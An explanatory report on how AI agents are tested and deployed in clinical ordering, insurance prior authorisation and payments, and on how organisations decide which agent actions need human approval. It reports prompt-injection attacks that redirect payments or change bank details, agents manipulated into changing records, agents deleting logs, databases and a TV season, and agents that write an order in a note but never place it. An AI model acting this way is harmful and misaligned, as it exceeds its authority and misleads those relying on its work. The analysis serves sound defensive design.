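Researchers use copies of health records to test whether an agent can order medicines, because testing on real patients could harm them. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is the best-known early test. It used a simulated record containing the anonymised histories of 100 patients, about 785,000 entries in all, and 300 tasks written by two physicians. Agents reached the record through FHIR, the standard commercial record systems use to exchange data. They had nine functions, such as searching for a laboratory result or creating a medication order, and at most eight rounds to finish a task.

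In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium and orders a supplement if it is low. The instructed dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) for every 0.1 the level is below 3.5. If the latest result is 3.1, which is 0.4 too low, the agent should order 4 × 10 = 40 mEq by mouth, under the correct drug code. A program checks the order against rules the researchers wrote by hand.

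In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the highest overall score, completing 69.67% of tasks. It completed 85.33% of the tasks that only required finding information, but 54% of those that required an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on the action tasks, at 71.33%, but completed barely half of the information tasks. Developers have long since replaced both models.

MedAgentBench tests whether an agent can write a correct order, but not whether the record is correct afterwards. Jiang and colleagues sent only the agents' searches to the simulated record. When an agent issued an order, the software checked that the request was readable, reported success and changed nothing, because resetting the record for every task would have taken too long. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark, which added calculation tools and a memory that stores new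 instructions after each failure. Higher scores on that version may partly reflect practice on the same kinds of task.

The grader also doesn't check how the agent arrived at its order. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of correct runs. In 38 of them, the error was to delete the required laboratory check before the order and leave the order in place. MedAgentBench's grader passed all 38. An agent that ordered 40 mEq of potassium without checking the patient's level would therefore pass whenever that dose happened to be correct, but doing the same for a patient whose potassium is already high could be dangerous.

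Many newer benchmarks use language models to judge what fixed rules can't score. Ghafouri found that six such judges, shown only an agent's final answer, couldn't tell runs with inserted errors from correct ones and wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the judges also saw the agent's tool calls and what the record system returned, they could distinguish most faulty runs from correct ones, and they wrongly flagged 7% of the correct runs. The judges combined with a rule-based checker that could see the full record caught 97% of the inserted errors. However, real mistakes may be less clear-cut than inserted ones, and scripts, not agents, produced nearly all of the correct medication orders she started from.

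### Harder tests, and the orders that agents forget to place

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work. It adapts 100 tasks from cases in which a primary care doctor sent a specialist a written question. The agent has to search the patient's history, reach a judgement, place the orders and write up the plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Here the orders do change the simulated record, and scripts then check it for the right ones.

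The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 31.7%. Over three attempts at each of the 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 completed about 28 every time, failed about 43 every time, and succeeded at the other 29 only sometimes. A hospital that saw it complete one of those 29 tasks once could not rely on it to do so again.

About half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning. The two best models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, their reasoning was broadly correct but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a warning. When the action itself failed, the agent had usually written the correct step in its note but never placed the order.

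This mistake is easy to miss. If the note reads "start atorvastatin 40 mg" but no prescription exists, the next doctor to read it assumes that the patient is taking the drug. Doctors might discover the mistake only months later, when a cholesterol test shows no improvement. Failed actions made up a similar share of failures in weak and strong models, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability. That is only partly convincing, because GPT-5.5 made fewer errors of every kind, including this one, than Claude Opus 4.6.

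*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) tested newer models more broadly, giving six agents 75 tasks that used real patient data. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. The agents place no orders, so the test measures how well they can read and analyse a patient's data.

Images made some of that reading harder. CT and MRI scans, which are three-dimensional, were among the most difficult material, while agents did comparatively well at choosing tumour areas on microscope slides. An agent fails a CT task if it gets even one abnormality wrong.

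*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a website as a clerk would. The agents generally did better when they received a page's buttons and fields as structured text than when they saw only a screenshot. Real portals seldom provide such clean data, so hospitals often won't have that choice. None of these benchmarks tests speech, although patients make many of their appointments by telephone.

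Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an agent placed orders for current patients in a live record. Some researchers have compared agents' decisions with the care hospitals gave past patients. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent, Decision2Care, that records the choices behind each order and checks the order against the patient's allergies and kidney function. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose a combination that included ceftriaxone, a drug from the same family. The check is meant to catch choices like this, and a reviewer can use the record to follow the steps that led to the final order.

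A live trial may come from cardiology. In January 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H launched ADVOCATE, a programme to build an agent for heart disease that the country's medical regulator would authorise. Chen, Qin and Chen (2026), in *From assistance to autonomy*, say the agent is meant to provide care around the clock, but they report no results from it.

### Asking an insurer for permission

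In the United States, a doctor's staff check whether a patient's insurance plan requires prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before treatment. If it does, they collect the notes that show the patient qualifies and submit them through a website or by fax. A nurse at the insurer compares the request with the company's policy. If a policy on back scans requires six weeks of physiotherapy first and the notes mention only four, the nurse passes the case to a physician. The patient's doctor can ask to speak to that physician and can appeal against a refusal.

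PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) reports that AI adoption is accelerating in prior authorisation and medical billing, and cites an estimate of $350 billion a year in administrative waste in American healthcare. At MUSC Health, according to Becker's Hospital Review, agents complete 40% of prior authorisations without human involvement, in about one minute instead of 30. That would save about 19 hours of work per 100 requests (40 × 29 minutes). Staff still handle the other 60, which are presumably harder. The account gives neither an error rate nor the share of the agents' requests that insurers approved.

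Bedi and colleagues tested the same kind of work on copies of a health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The best agent completed 38.3% of the prior authorisation tasks and 25% of the appeals. The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with MUSC's 40%, which is the share of all requests that went through without staff. The hospital can leave difficult cases to people, but the benchmark deliberately includes difficult cases, such as requests that the agent should refuse to submit.

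Agents did much better on single steps than on whole tasks. One based on GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the steps right, but a task has about a dozen scored steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. Agents often skipped downloading and attaching documents, or had lost a detail from the patient's record by the time they reached the insurer's form. Part of the problem is a lack of training on such tasks. After training on 100 of the tasks, a smaller open model completed 40% of the remaining 35, up from about 17%.

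Insurers can use agents too. Chen and colleagues first had an agent prepare and submit requests on 23 tasks, and it succeeded at 30.4% of them. When they added a second agent on the insurer's side, using the same model, and required both to pass every check, the success rate fell to zero. In most cases the insurer's agent never finished the physician's part of the decision. Five tasks called for a conversation between the two sides' doctors, but neither agent requested one.

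The score of zero out of 23 could be partly bad luck. On a separate set of tasks, the same model succeeded as an insurer 32% of the time. If the two sides failed independently, both would succeed about 10% of the time (0.304 × 0.32), or in roughly two of the 23 tasks. The way they failed is more informative than the score, because a request that nobody finishes deciding leaves a patient waiting, just as a wrong decision might.

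### Medicare's experiment with AI review

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally required prior authorisation for very few services. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

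CMS has a reasonable case for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), an otherwise critical article, acknowledges that this can encourage them to order more. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and it chose services it considers prone to fraud or of little value to patients.

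The first months went badly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

- Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three.
- Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters at all.
- Virtix Health in Washington drew complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
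- Innovaccer in Ohio missed an extended deadline for opening its website, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

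The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the EFF that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

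This is strong evidence that patients waited longer, but it is little evidence about the quality of the AI. A missing website or an unsent letter is an administrative failure that could also happen at a company without AI. The number of denials doesn't measure the AI's quality either, because some of the 5,944 may have spared patients a useless procedure, which is the purpose of the pilot. To judge the software, CMS would need independent doctors to review a sample of approvals and denials and record how often they disagreed with each. In June, Democratic lawmakers pressed the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

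A Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed in July, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why a clinician must review a denial

Under WISeR's rules, a human clinician must review every denial, but approvals don't require this review, so software could approve a request by itself.

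It makes sense to treat denials differently from approvals, because a denial overrules a doctor who has seen the patient and recommended the treatment. Without the rule, a program could do this with no other clinician involved.

The companies' pay is a second reason, because CMS gives them a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. If the share were 10%, denying a $1,500 injection would earn the company $150, and approving it would earn nothing. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on quality. But if the patient didn't appeal, the company would keep the $150 even if the denial was wrong.

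The objection is that wrong approvals also do harm. An unnecessary nerve stimulator puts a patient through surgery at Medicare's expense. These mistakes are also harder to find, because the patient, the doctor and the hospital all got what they asked for.

Whether clinicians should also check approvals depends on the procedure. Suppose software approves 850 requests for the $1,500 injection and 40 of those patients don't meet the criteria. Medicare spends $60,000 on those injections, and 40 people have a needle put close to the spine for a treatment that is unlikely to help them. If a clinician took ten minutes to check each approval and cost $150 an hour, checking all 850 would cost about $21,000. The checks would pay for themselves if they caught 15 of the 40 mistakes. For a harmless $200 service, 40 mistakes would cost only $8,000, so the checks would lose money. A rule that exempts every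 approval from clinician review is therefore too broad, at least for surgery and other expensive or risky procedures.

The rule's effect also depends on whether clinicians examine the denials or merely sign them, a problem wherever people approve a machine's work. The rule doesn't cover delay either. If a request sits undecided for 23 days, no clinician has to look at it because it hasn't been denied, but the patient still goes without treatment. Requiring human review could lengthen the wait if a company employs too few clinicians to review the cases its software flags for denial. CMS could treat any request as approved once the deadline passes. Some unnecessary procedures would then go ahead, but the company would lose its share of the savings on every request it failed to decide in time.

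## Buying, paying and approving transactions

Buying something involves proposing the purchase, approving it and sending the money. A shopper at a till does all three. Companies usually divide these powers, so that the clerk who enters a bill cannot also approve it and send the payment. If one person could do everything, a single mistake or dishonest employee could empty the account. An AI agent that "handles payments" may only be able to propose them, or it may also be able to approve its own proposals and send the money.

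### An invoice, from scan to payment

Suppose a clinic orders 200 boxes of examination gloves at $8.40 a box. The supplier has only 180, so it delivers those, and a storeroom clerk records the number. A scanned bill for 180 boxes, totaling $1,512, then arrives by email.

The agent reads the supplier's name, the invoice number, the quantity, the price, the total and the bank account. It retrieves the order and the delivery record and compares the three documents, which accountants call a *three-way match*. The price matches the order and the quantity matches the delivery, so the agent proposes payment. If the bill is small and everything matches, fixed rules approve it and the payment system sends the money on the due date. Any other bill goes on hold, with a note for the clerk giving the reason.

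If the agent misreads the total as $7,512, simple arithmetic should catch the error, because 180 × $8.40 is $1,512. A smaller error could get through, because many offices accept differences of perhaps 1% to avoid holding bills over rounding or postage. A total misread as $1,521 would fall within that limit, but it would cost the clinic only $9. Bills without an order are riskier. If the agent reads an electricity bill of $1,210 as $7,210, there is no delivery record to check it against. The best remaining check is to compare the amount with the clinic's past payments to this supplier, none of which came close to it.

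It is also safer for the agent to read the bill before it retrieves the purchase order. If the purchase order is already in a language model's context, the model may read a smudged figure on the bill as the figure in the order. The two would then match even if the bill actually showed a different number.

A supplier may send a reminder with the invoice number typed as "GL1043" instead of "GL-1043", and a search for identical numbers will miss the duplicate. A check against the delivery record should still catch it, as long as the first payment marked all 180 boxes as paid for, because nothing remains to be billed. The agent can also create a duplicate itself if the connection drops before a payment is confirmed and it sends the request again, as the scheduling agent in the CT example did after an error. Every request for the same bill should therefore carry the same reference number, so that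 the payment system can refuse a repeat.

A changed bank account is the most dangerous of these faults because the three-way match doesn't detect it. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email can send the genuine bill with a different account number. The gloves arrived and the price is right, so every figure agrees. The agent has to compare the account on the bill with the one the clinic has on file, and hold the payment if they differ. A person should then phone the supplier, using a number from the clinic's own records, not the one on the bill.

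This check works only if the agent cannot edit the supplier file. If it can both edit the file and make payments, one convincing email from a fraudster could lead it to change the account on file and send the fraudster $1,512. The bill might also contain hidden text telling the language model to make the change, an attack known as *prompt injection*. These attacks succeed less often against better models, but an agent without permission to change the account can't do so even when it is deceived.

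### What a payment mandate binds

When an agent shops for a consumer, the powers are split among companies that may know nothing about one another. The shop needs to know that the customer wants the goods, and the card company that she agreed to pay. Until now both have relied on her pressing "buy" herself. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which replaces that click with a *payment mandate*, a signed record of what a customer authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. Google has since released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the customer is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards.

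AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the company that supplies the card details (in effect the customer's wallet). According to the documentation of UCP, Google's wider standard for carts and checkouts, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

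If the customer is present, she sees the final cart and approves it. If she is away, she approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent picks a cart that fits. The examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* can be put together into one such purchase, of a pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9:

1. The agent writes down the conditions and repeats them back to the customer. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model in control, displays them. She confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the software signs two "open" mandates. They allow one pair, from one named shop, for at most $200, within one hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them could not use them.
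2. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it. The software computes a *hash* of the signed cart, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered a single detail.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this particular cart at $199. Both contain the hash, which ties the payment to these shoes.
4. The wallet compares the closed payment mandate with the customer's limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment token.
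5. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed and that it meets her conditions. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the money. Both return signed receipts.

In the sample data, the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open one. Other attempts would go differently:

| What the agent attempts | What happens |
|---|---|
| $205 at the named shop | The wallet refuses, because the price is over the limit |
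| $150 for the same shoes at another shop | The wallet refuses, although the customer would save money |
| $199 at the named shop, 90 minutes later | The mandate has expired |
| $199, but the cart changes after the agent signs | The hash no longer matches, and the shop refuses |
| A purchase under a condition the wallet's software doesn't recognise | The check counts as failed, and the wallet can ask the customer to approve the final cart |

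A mandate can also cover repeated payments. For example, it might allow one payment a month, up to twelve times, within a total budget of $1,000. A subscription at $80 a month would fit within the budget because it would cost $960 in total. If the price rose to $90 after six months, the first eleven payments would come to $930, and the wallet would reject the twelfth because it would bring the total to $1,020. To enforce the budget, the wallet must track how much the agent has already spent.

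The specification is still inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so 20000 means $200, but one of its short examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and the budget example appears to be in dollars. Two companies that read the units differently could disagree about a limit by a factor of 100.

The rule against using one mandate for two purchases at once is also weaker than it looks, because AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for following it, even though the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. A cautiously designed wallet would enforce the rule itself.

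### What the signatures prove

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw and signed. If the agent paid $230 against a limit of $200, these records would quickly make it clear that it exceeded its instructions and that somebody failed to check. AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

The signatures can't show that the purchase was sensible. Suppose the customer asked for shoes to run in, and the agent found the gold trainers near the top of a search and wrote them into the conditions. It repeated the conditions back to her, and she approved them with her thumbprint without reading closely. The price, shop and time are all within the limits, so every check passes, even though the shoes are collector's trainers that she can't run in. AP2 explicitly doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants.

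How much a signed approval proves about the customer's consent depends on who holds the signing key. In one arrangement, a separate issuer, such as a bank, gives the customer a digital credential that she uses to sign her approval. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on her behalf after obtaining her consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler, but the shop has to rely on that company's claim that she agreed at all. AP2 requires the company to keep the key inaccessible to the agent, since an agent with the key could approve its own purchases.

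### Other schemes, and how much agents buy

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which ChatGPT uses. The shop gives the agent access to its checkout, and Stripe can issue a token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. These limits are much the same as in the shoe example, but ACP puts them in the token, while AP2 also gives the shop and the wallet a signed statement of the customer's conditions to check for themselves.

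The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent prove its identity with every request to a shop, which helps the shop tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot but doesn't establish what the customer wanted. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to keep a tamper-proof record of what the customer authorised. These efforts may converge, because a FIDO Alliance payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is building its specifications on AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

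Most purchases by agents currently bypass the protocols. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, gives figures for the company's network of shops in the week of 23 November 2026. About 80% of agents' orders went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. In early September the share had been 15%. Meta released its Muse agent later that month, and by late November Muse placed 53% of the orders. ChatGPT placed 18% through ACP, and Google placed 2% through UCP. AP2 is designed to work with UCP, so AP2 mandates probably covered very few of the agents' purchases on this network.

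Customers can set spending limits without the shop's help. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a "Wallet" that OpenAI introduced in November. It connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer chooses. These limits protect the customer's money, but they don't give the shop a signed record of which goods the customer wanted.

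AI agents account for a small share of purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. The agents' orders equal about 0.05% of that total, and their share is smaller if Stripe's total has grown since. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions.

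Some published figures are much larger, but they measure other things. Before the sales, Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global spending that week, about 21%. Such figures typically include purchases in which a person asked a chatbot for ideas and then bought the product herself. Forter reports that agents' orders reached 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but we can't tell their share of all orders without knowing how many they placed in 2025, which may have been a small number.

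Agents could still catch on quickly. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that the technology was three months old and that people who had tried it seemed to be coming back. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Payments between businesses may grow sooner. On an October earnings call, Visa said these payments showed promise while AI-driven commerce overall remained low (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*).

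### How often agents buy the right thing

Shoppers have some reason to be cautious. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test in which 22 models from 12 developers attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The simulated customer doesn't state all their needs at the start, so the agent has to ask. To pass, the agent must find out enough to justify its decision, and then either choose something suitable or decline to buy if nothing fits.

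*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the models passed 57.2% of their attempts. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest.

The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) gives further results in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, including a slightly lower overall pass rate of 56.6%. In one task, the customer wants a television, mentions a brand that friends recommended and has a membership with a retailer. The agent has to find out the customer's budget, which video formats the television must support and whether it needs to be good for games. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 68% of their attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

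In 53% of the failed attempts, the agent still bought something, so nearly a quarter of all attempts (0.43 × 0.53) ended in a purchase that was wrong or that the agent had no good grounds to make. A mandate would have stopped few of these purchases if the price and the shop were within its limits.

Visa markets its payment services for agents as an answer to the distrust, so it benefits if people believe that the problem is real and that its services solve it. But it had little reason to make the models look worse than they are. The test also doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, so it doesn't show whether the agents could have completed the orders correctly.

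Visa ran every task three times with each model, which makes it possible to ask how often a model succeeds every time. Researchers call this *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The measure pass@k is instead the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which for the same agent over eight attempts would be more than 99.99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several pieces of code and keep the one that works, but not a customer who needs every purchase to be right.

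In Visa's test, models passed all three runs of a task 33% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the figure would have been about 19% (0.57³). The actual figure is higher because the chance of success varies by task and model, and much of the 33% comes from models that handle particular tasks reliably. In the other two-thirds of model-task pairs, the model failed at least once but still passed roughly a third of its attempts. One success therefore doesn't reliably predict the next, as was also true of the clinical agents in PhysicianBench.

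The measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, who might want to exchange an item or change a flight. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. This comparison would catch an agent that is polite and explains the refund policy correctly but credits the wrong order. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop its pass^8 was below 25%.

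A follow-up, *τ²-bench* (2025), added telecom support tasks in which the customer also has to act, such as by changing a phone setting. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 96.7% of these tasks. If attempts were independent, that would give a pass^8 of only about 76%.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent does many different jobs once each. If the clinic's agent handles 99% of invoices correctly and its mistakes are independent, it has a 13% chance of getting through 200 invoices without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰). Real mistakes often come in clusters, for example because the agent misreads one supplier's unusual layout every time. Clustering makes a month without mistakes more likely and the fault easier to find.

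### Markets where both sides use agents

Businesses can use agents too, and these may be built to win the sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with 100 agents for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants and home-improvement firms. Each customer's agent received a request, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of the offers. The researchers then measured how much value the customers got.

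With ideal search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome. They did much worse with realistic search and more businesses to choose from. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. In a real market, businesses would soon learn to answer quickly and spend less on quality.

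The team also let some businesses cheat, with tactics ranging from invented awards to prompt injection. Under some of the injection attacks, several models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the cheating businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A mandate that names the permitted sellers would block payments to an unknown cheat, but an agent could still take the first offer from a permitted seller, so that weakness needs a different remedy.

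### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent with real goods and money. Anthropic, working with the safety company Andon Labs, had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, and employees talked it into selling items at a loss, including tungsten cubes.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes the project's second phase, in which Claudius ran on the newer Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for its stock, keep records on customers and browse suppliers' websites. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a simple procedure that required Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before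 quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also divided the work between two agents and a person. Claudius made proposals, a second agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions, and a person made the purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment interface. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

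Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its AI chief executive, Cash. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It turned down over a hundred, so it must have allowed more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These cost the shop more than discounts do, because taking 20% off a $10 item loses $2, while refunding it loses all $10.

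A likely reason is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, and neither agent identified a problem. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second approval is most useful when the approver is likely to notice something the proposer missed, which was often not the case here.

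The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and the employees grew tired of pushing for discounts, which would have helped the shop even without those changes. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over the testing, they found new ways to get things for free.

One employee nearly gained the power to approve transactions. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, somebody claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague named Mihir. Claudius believed the claim. When it was then asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash. As with the changed bank account on the invoice, a message was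 enough to make the agent change a record that it should not have been able to change.

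## Deciding which actions may run without a person's approval

When an agent can write to other systems, someone has to decide which of its actions take effect immediately and which wait for a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, advises that the system's designers or operators make this decision, never the agent.

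Suppose a small clinic has an agent that books visits, renews prescriptions, refunds fees and pays suppliers. To decide which actions need a person's approval, the clinic can list everything the agent could do, rate each action by the harm a mistake would cause, and set how independently the agent may take it.

### Listing everything the agent could do

An agent's write access usually permits more than its job requires. The login that lets the clinic's agent pay suppliers may also let it add suppliers, change their bank accounts, delete invoices and raise its own payment limit. All of these actions belong on the list, because a mistake or a fraudulent message could lead the agent to take any of them. The clinic should build the list from each system's permission settings, because a job description covers only what the agent is meant to do. The list is longest for an agent that works through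 an ordinary screen and browser. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same computer.

The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on a company's machines. An employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which might have revealed an intruder, even though the employee had no authority to order this.

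Similar things have happened to real companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. If an agent's job never involves deleting anything, the owner can withdraw its permission to delete, and then nobody has to approve or review deletions.

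### Rating the actions and assigning levels

For each remaining action, the clinic asks how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon somebody would notice and who would be harmed. Noticing early matters because people can only undo a mistake they know about. A clerk can move a badly timed appointment in seconds, but the man with suspected bowel cancer in the earlier example might have waited nine weeks before anyone noticed the mistake in his. It also matters who would be harmed, because patients have no part in choosing the settings.

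The clinic can then choose among four levels:

- *Suggest only*: the agent drafts something, and a person carries it out.
- *Act after approval*: the agent prepares the action, which takes effect once a person accepts it.
- *Act and be reviewed*: the action takes effect, and a person checks it soon afterwards.
- *Act alone within limits*: software blocks anything outside set limits, and people look only at alerts and occasional samples.

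For this clinic, the result might look like this:

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Who bears the harm? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | Low | A second message corrects it | Days | Patient | Act alone within limits |
| Refund a $40 fee | Low | Sometimes | Weeks, or never | Clinic | Act alone within limits |
| Book a routine visit | Usually low | Yes, before the date | Days to weeks | Patient | Act and be reviewed |
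| Renew a blood-pressure drug at the same dose | Usually moderate | Only until the patient takes it | Weeks to months | Patient | Act after approval, at least at first |
| Pay a $5,000 invoice | High | Rarely | Days to weeks | Clinic | Act after approval |
| Change the dose of a blood thinner | Grave | No, once a bleed starts | Hours to weeks | Patient | Suggest only |
| Change a supplier's bank account | High | Not once the money has gone | Weeks | Clinic and supplier | Withdraw the permission |

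Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, the Singapore automation software company Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step, according to IMDA. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now run without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

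The account gives no error rates, and one of the ratings is doubtful. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is true when the right person asks. But if an impostor persuades the agent to reset a manager's password and then copies files, the company can lock the account again but can't recover what was copied. It is therefore better to rate an action by its worst plausible outcome than by its usual one.

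### A scale of autonomy and a framework that rejects autonomous prescribing

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the person who uses the agent. Their own example is a research report, but the levels can also describe a prescription renewal:

| Level | The person's role | A renewal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The doctor handles the renewal and asks the agent to find the last blood test |
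| 2 | Collaborator | The doctor and the agent divide the work, and the doctor can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the doctor for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and asks the doctor only to sign or to clear an obstacle |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sends the order, and the doctor can read the log or switch the agent off |

They mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its ability. The five-level scale makes that choice explicit. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

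Feng and colleagues also argue that level 5, full autonomy, may be justified if the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything outside it, or if the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most other cases.

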